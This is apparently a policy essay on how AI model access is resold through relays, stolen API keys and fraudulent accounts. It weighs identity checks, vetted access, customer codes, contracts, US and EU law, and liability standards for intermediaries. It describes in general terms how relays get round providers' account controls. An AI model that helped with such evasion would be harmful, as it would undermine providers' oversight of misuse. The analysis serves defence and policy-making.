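
For years, people have proposed independent bodies to attribute state hacking. In 2017, Microsoft called for an organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and researchers at the think tank RAND proposed a consortium of technical and policy experts that would exclude governments. Neither body exists in that form. Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues have studied how a transnational institution might make attributions more credible.

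An independent body reviewing AI companies' claims would face an additional problem, because much of the evidence consists of customers' private conversations. Reviewers could read selected records on the company's premises and publish only whether the evidence supported the company's stated confidence. They wouldn't have to identify the sponsor themselves to check for the mistake in the invented example, where investigators treat office hours and holidays as separate clues. They could also ask whether the company used "state-sponsored" to mean an intelligence agency, a contractor or a group that a state merely tolerated.

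Such reviewers might still never see the decisive evidence if it came from an intelligence agency, and then they could say only that the company's own records did not prove the case. People could also question their independence if the AI companies paid them or chose which cases they saw. China would have little reason to accept the findings of a body made up of Americans and their allies, while a body with members from rival states might never agree on a case like GTG-1002.

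## What should intermediaries have to know and pass on?

Governments that pursue state proxies have mostly targeted the hackers. Hakmeh and colleagues want governments to target the proxies' suppliers too. They also want formal arrangements with technology and financial companies that set clear duties and protect cooperating companies from lawsuits.

An AI relay also has suppliers. Honest wrappers use many of the same ones, so a rule that hurts relays could also hurt ordinary software companies.

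### What a relay depends on

A relay needs a website, a way to take payment and a steady supply of accounts. Okta investigated Poison Claude, the relay that ran on free credits, and reported it to Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and can hide where they are hosted. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the relay's main site, but by mid-July 2026 it had declined to act against a second address the relay used.

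Payments are also hard to block. Poison Claude took five cryptocurrencies, and Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) describes how cryptocurrency helps this market work. The Beijing resellers take yuan through Chinese payment apps, which American authorities can't easily control. But governments can sanction a service that supports many criminals at once. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* announced sanctions on one such service, Xinbi Guarantee, a Chinese-language criminal marketplace.

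The most important supplier, though, is the AI provider. A hacktivist front can move to another web host, but a relay has nothing to sell without accounts at a provider or a cloud platform. Most proposals therefore start with the account and then add ways to learn more about the people behind it.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | The person or company that holds the account | Mostly voluntary |
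| Vetted access | Who wants a model's riskier abilities, and why | Voluntary programmes |
| Coded identifiers | Which of a wrapper's customers sent a request | Optional |
| Contract terms | Who owns a customer, and whether it resells access | In force, but only for those who agree to them |
| Log-keeping | Who sent a request weeks or months earlier | Mostly company policy |

### Checking the account holder

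Under "know your customer" rules, banks must find out who their customers are and who ultimately owns a company that opens an account. AI providers have started to do something similar for some accounts.

Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user may have to show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and take a live selfie. Anyone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the documents. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy the images.

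It is unclear how many people this affects. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that a spokesman said the checks were for a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. Anthropic's help page also mentions access to "certain capabilities" and routine checks. Anthropic had not published any totals by 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

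Fraudsters can get past identity checks, for instance with false documents. The checks may still damage relays by making each account more expensive. An account with $100 of free credit earned Poison Claude about $5 to $15. Suppose each attempt to open an account costs $2. If every attempt succeeds, a working account also costs $2. If a check stops nine attempts in ten, the relay spends:

$2 ÷ 0.1 = $20

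That is more than a fraudster can earn from the account. Okta recommends a different obstacle, passkeys, which are login credentials tied to a person's device. It has not yet seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks, but it sells the technology, and fraudsters have little reason to learn to beat passkeys while most services don't require them.

None of this would have helped the dental-supply firm in the earlier example. A check on the account holder would have confirmed that it was a real dental supplier, because the thief used the firm's account instead of opening one. A better defence against theft is to make stolen credentials expire. Okta wants providers to replace API keys that work indefinitely with short-lived tokens. The extortionists whom Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks, whereas a one-hour token would have worked for an hour at most.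 However, under Okta's scheme the customer's software gets new tokens with a longer-lasting secret, and a thief who stole that secret could also get new tokens until the firm replaced it.

### Vetted access for security work

Some requests are dangerous from one person and useful from another. After its July break-in, Hugging Face asked the leading commercial models for help analysing the malware, and they refused. Under vetted access, a provider relaxes such restrictions for people who have shown who they are and why they need to do the work. OpenAI started one such programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in early 2026. Anthropic at first offered its Claude Mythos model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software.

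Vetting gives the provider a good reason to ask detailed questions, and a security company has less cause to object to them than a student who wants help with an essay does. Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, a distillation case, involved its most capable models. That is encouraging, but those models also have other safeguards, so it is impossible to tell how much vetting contributed.

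A vetted firm can become an intermediary by building the model into a product, and the provider then has to trust the firm to choose its customers well. Anyone who steals the firm's key also gets a model with fewer restrictions. Vetted access therefore makes short-lived credentials and good records more important.

### Codes instead of names

A wrapper can help a provider tell the wrapper's customers apart without naming them. Suppose a homework-tutoring app has 10,000 pupils. The company that runs it gives each pupil a code and attaches it to all of that pupil's requests. If the provider sees a request for help with a fraud, it can block the attached code and alert the company, which can look up the pupil. Without codes, the provider has to cut off all 10,000 pupils or none. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs both have an optional field for such a code.

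The way a company makes the codes affects how private they are. If it just runs each pupil's phone number through a hash, a public formula that turns the number into a meaningless string, the provider could run every possible number through the same formula and look for a match. There are 10 billion ten-digit numbers, so a computer that tried a billion a second would need 10 seconds. The company can prevent this by mixing in a secret that it never shares.

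If every wrapper uses its own secret, the same person has a different code in each application. The provider then can't discover that a pupil who uses the homework tutor has also asked a medical app about an illness, but investigators can't connect a criminal's requests across applications either. For most uses this is probably a fair trade-off, since a provider that sees something serious can still ask each wrapper about its own customer.

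Codes help only if the wrapper sends accurate ones. A relay has no reason to, and the provider would have trouble checking them. Codes also depend on the wrapper keeping a record of whom each one belongs to. If the tutoring company deletes its list of codes after a week and the provider keeps requests for 30 days, nobody can match a request's code to a person for most of that month. The company could keep the list for longer than anyone keeps the conversations, because a list of codes and names reveals much less about people than what they wrote.

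### What contracts can and cannot do

Providers already set conditions on who may use their models. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) describes itself as a contract that includes the company's usage policy. A new version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, the new version covers customers who reach Claude through cloud platforms and people who use other companies' applications.

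Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* bars organisations that are more than 50 per cent owned by companies from places such as China, wherever those organisations operate. Other providers have set different limits. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed supplying the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. So a customer that one provider turns away may be able to buy a similar model from a competitor.

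A contract is also weak against users at the far end of a chain of intermediaries. A relay's customers may never have seen the provider's terms, and customers whose requests Moonshot forwarded to Claude without telling them would have had no reason to look for those terms. In practice, the provider can close the account or sue the people it can find.

The Atlantic Council proposes requiring every reseller and business customer in the chain to disclose its owners. It bases this on experience with commercial spyware companies, whose founders and staff often reappear at new companies after an old one attracts scrutiny, so it also wants officials to track individuals as well as company names. That could help with shell companies like the one that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax. It would do little about resellers who never register a company, as seemed true of most of the shadow APIs that Zhang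 and colleagues studied.

### American law

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The department had not finalized the proposal when the Biden administration ended a year later, and President Trump then revoked the order behind the part that dealt with AI training. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) still treated such checks as something that a bill on remote access to computing power would make necessary in the future. The House of Representatives has passed that bill, but the Senate had not by mid-November.

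The Commerce Department then acted without waiting for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from getting around chip export limits by renting chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November, advanced chips have needed a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres with such customers must identify their end users.

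This rule is the closest thing in American law to a duty to know who the end user is. But it covers renting computing power, which someone who buys Claude's answers from a relay isn't doing. So it does not seem to require the relay, or an honest wrapper, to identify anyone.

A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026 comes closer to covering relays. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would give the government 180 days to identify foreign organisations that carry out distillation attacks, along with "fraudulent account network providers". The government would publish a list of the attackers and would have to consider putting the organisations on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them. The president could choose to freeze their property. The bill still needed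 to pass the full House and the Senate, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill.

The US government may not need a new law to pursue resellers. Feldman and two co-authors argue that it already has the tools. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, also thinks existing powers are sufficient, and would use sanctions against industrial-scale fraud rather than distillation as such. Focusing on fraud is useful for distinguishing a relay that opens thousands of accounts under false names, which is fraud whatever its customers ask, from an honest wrapper with a customer who misbehaves.

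Providers also need to be able to warn each other, since a relay that loses its accounts at one company can move to the next. Just Security reports that American AI companies share little about distillation because they are unsure what competition law allows them to share. In 2014, American regulators addressed a similar worry about cyber threats by stating that competition law should not prevent companies from sharing information about such threats. Congress wrote that protection into law the following year. A similar statement about fraudulent accounts would take little effort and would help providers whatever else Congress decides.

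A provider ordered to exclude certain users may have to cut off everyone if it can't tell who those users are. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no way to check nationality on that scale, so the order effectively shut the models down worldwide. The piece summarises an article by the law professor Rozenshtein, who criticised the order for applying no clear standard. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog casts doubt on whether the order fitted export law, partly because it targeted the models themselves, whereas users receive only the models' answers.

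### European law

Some European Union rules resemble some of these measures, but none was written with relays in mind. The Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to collect a trader's name, contact details, identity document and payment account before letting the trader sell to consumers. This could identify a reseller that advertised on a European marketplace, but the requirement doesn't cover one that sells through its own website.

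The EU's AI Act makes information flow mainly in the other direction. Companies that develop general-purpose models must give technical documentation to the businesses that build on them, but those businesses don't have to tell the developer who their customers are. The act does require logs from "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, to be kept for at least six months. That requirement was due to start in August 2026, before the EU moved to postpone it, and it wouldn't cover most wrappers anyway.

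Data protection law limits what the EU could require. Companies may collect only the personal data they need and may not keep it longer than necessary. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a law that made telecoms companies store records of everybody's communications. A duty to store everyone's conversations with AI models would probably face the same challenge, but a duty to keep a list of codes would be easier to defend.

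### Knew, should have known, or liable regardless

Rules about what intermediaries must know have little effect unless breaking them has consequences. Lawmakers could hold an intermediary responsible for a customer's misuse only if it knew about the misuse, if it knew or should have known, or regardless of what it knew.

| | Only if it knew | Also if it should have known | In every case |
|---|---|---|---|
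| Honest wrapper | Responsible if it keeps serving a customer after a clear warning | Responsible if it neglected reasonable precautions | Responsible for every customer's misuse |
| Careless reseller | Usually escapes, because it never asked | Responsible if a simple check would have exposed the customer | Responsible |
| Firm whose key was stolen | Responsible if it leaves the key active after learning of the theft | Depends on how it lost the key | Responsible for what the thief does |

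Outside AI, an intermediary's liability can depend on what it knew. *Beijing Regulators Fine IT Firm for Operating Tech Infrastructure* (2026) describes a contractor that maintained the software for a cryptocurrency pyramid scheme. Regulators fined it 930,000 yuan (about $130,000) because they found that it had knowingly helped. In the EU, companies that host other people's content are generally not liable for illegal material that they don't know about, provided they remove it quickly once they learn of it.

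This standard is fair to honest wrappers but rewards resellers for not asking questions. American export law partly addresses this by treating someone who deliberately avoids the facts as if they knew them, but a reseller that was merely lazy could still escape responsibility. States disagree on a similar point about their own duty of due diligence, which some think applies only to attacks they actually know about.

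At the other extreme, American authorities can fine a company that breaks financial sanctions even if it didn't know it was dealing with a sanctioned person. A similar rule for AI would make intermediaries very careful, but it would be harsh on a firm whose key was stolen. According to Anthropic, in several of the ShinyHunters break-ins the attackers took AI keys from the victims' software suppliers, so the keys' owners may have done nothing wrong. A firm that could be fined for what a thief did with its key would also have a reason to hide the theft, even though the AI provider needs to hear about it as soon as possible.

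The middle standard can distinguish such a firm from a careless one. One of the same hackers downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in them. A developer who publishes a secret key in an app could reasonably have known that doing so was unsafe.

"Should have known" still needs a test. The American judge Learned Hand proposed one in 1947: a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If the precaution costs B, and lowers the probability of a loss L by P, skipping it is careless when:

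B < P × L

Suppose a reseller could check its 200 business customers for $5 each, or $1,000 in all, and the checks would lower the probability of a $500,000 break-in by one percentage point. The expected benefit is 0.01 × $500,000, or $5,000, so the reseller is careless if it doesn't check. Now suppose the homework tutor has 100,000 pupils. Checking them all would cost $500,000 for the same $5,000 benefit, so the company isn't careless if it doesn't ask for passports. But if it could set up codes for $2,000 and they reduced the risk just as much, it would be careless not to use them.

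The figures are invented, and a court would find P especially hard to estimate, because an attacker who couldn't use one model might have used another. Still, the test shows why different intermediaries should have to know different things. A reseller with a few large customers should know who they are, while a wrapper with many small customers should at least be able to tell them apart and stop one of them. Lawmakers could add the protection from lawsuits that Hakmeh and colleagues want by promising that an intermediary will not have to pay damages for a customer's crime if it passes on codes, keeps its list and responds quickly to warnings.

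Liability, whatever the standard, has little effect on resellers that nobody can find, such as those behind most shadow APIs. If lawmakers made intermediaries liable in every case, the honest businesses that run wrappers would pay the damages, because they can be found and have money to collect. Cutting off accounts and payments works better against anonymous relays.

### Privacy and exclusion

Identity checks create sensitive records about people who have done nothing wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* explains that Anthropic's system turns a user's selfie into a template of their face. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic's help page doesn't specify how long Persona, which Anthropic uses for the checks, keeps the data. The chat service Discord chose Persona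 for age checks in February 2026 but reversed the decision after users objected.

Anthropic replies that it uses the documents only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and does not train models on them. A thief or a government with a court order might still want a database that links names, faces and AI accounts. Providers can reduce this danger by asking fewer people for identification. They might need it from someone who wants a model to search for flaws in other people's software, but not from someone who wants help with a recipe.

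Identity checks also exclude some people. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, digital identity cards, student cards or temporary paper documents, so a refugee with only temporary papers could fail. Others have valid documents but appear to be rejected because of the country that issued them. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes a Russian citizen in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude, who reported losing a paid account immediately after submitting a Russian passport. People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences. EconoTimes found mixed reports from people with Chinese passports, some of whom kept their accounts.

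Anthropic's published rules depend on where people live and who owns a company, not on citizenship, and nobody has confirmed that nationality caused these suspensions. Some of the users may have broken other rules. But the users complained that they received little or no explanation, which makes mistakes hard to challenge. An honest intermediary, such as a university that knows its students, could help by giving them access through its own application and sending the provider a code for each one. A student without a passport could then use the model, and the university would be responsible for having checked the student's identity.

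### Burdens on small companies, and models nobody watches

Large companies can afford lawyers and verification services more easily than a solo app developer can. Just Security reports that industry groups worry about unintended consequences of the distillation bill, particularly the work it would create for cloud companies. It also acknowledges that putting a Chinese AI company on the Entity List would burden API intermediaries, some of which may be very small. Lawmakers can limit the burden by exempting the smallest firms, as the EU does with its rule on marketplace traders, but a complete exemption would give resellers a reason to stay small or split up. It would be safer to excuse small wrappers from checking documents but still expect them to use codes, which takes little work once a provider has built the field for them.

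Strict rules may also drive users to models that have no such checks. A Lawfare article reports that on OpenRouter, the service that forwards requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of the traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. It argues that the June shutdown taught foreign customers that relying on American AI is risky. The two percentages may not measure quite the same thing, and low prices probably explain much of the growth, so they are weak evidence that checks push people away. People who use these models through OpenRouter still have accounts that investigators can ask about, unlike people who run a model on their own computers.

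Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, and that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. Checks on access to commercial models have a similar limit. They are most useful for abilities that open-weight models don't yet have, and much less useful for tasks that anyone can do with a free download. Because the best open-weight models are only some months behind, providers would have to keep revising the list of abilities that justify an identity check.
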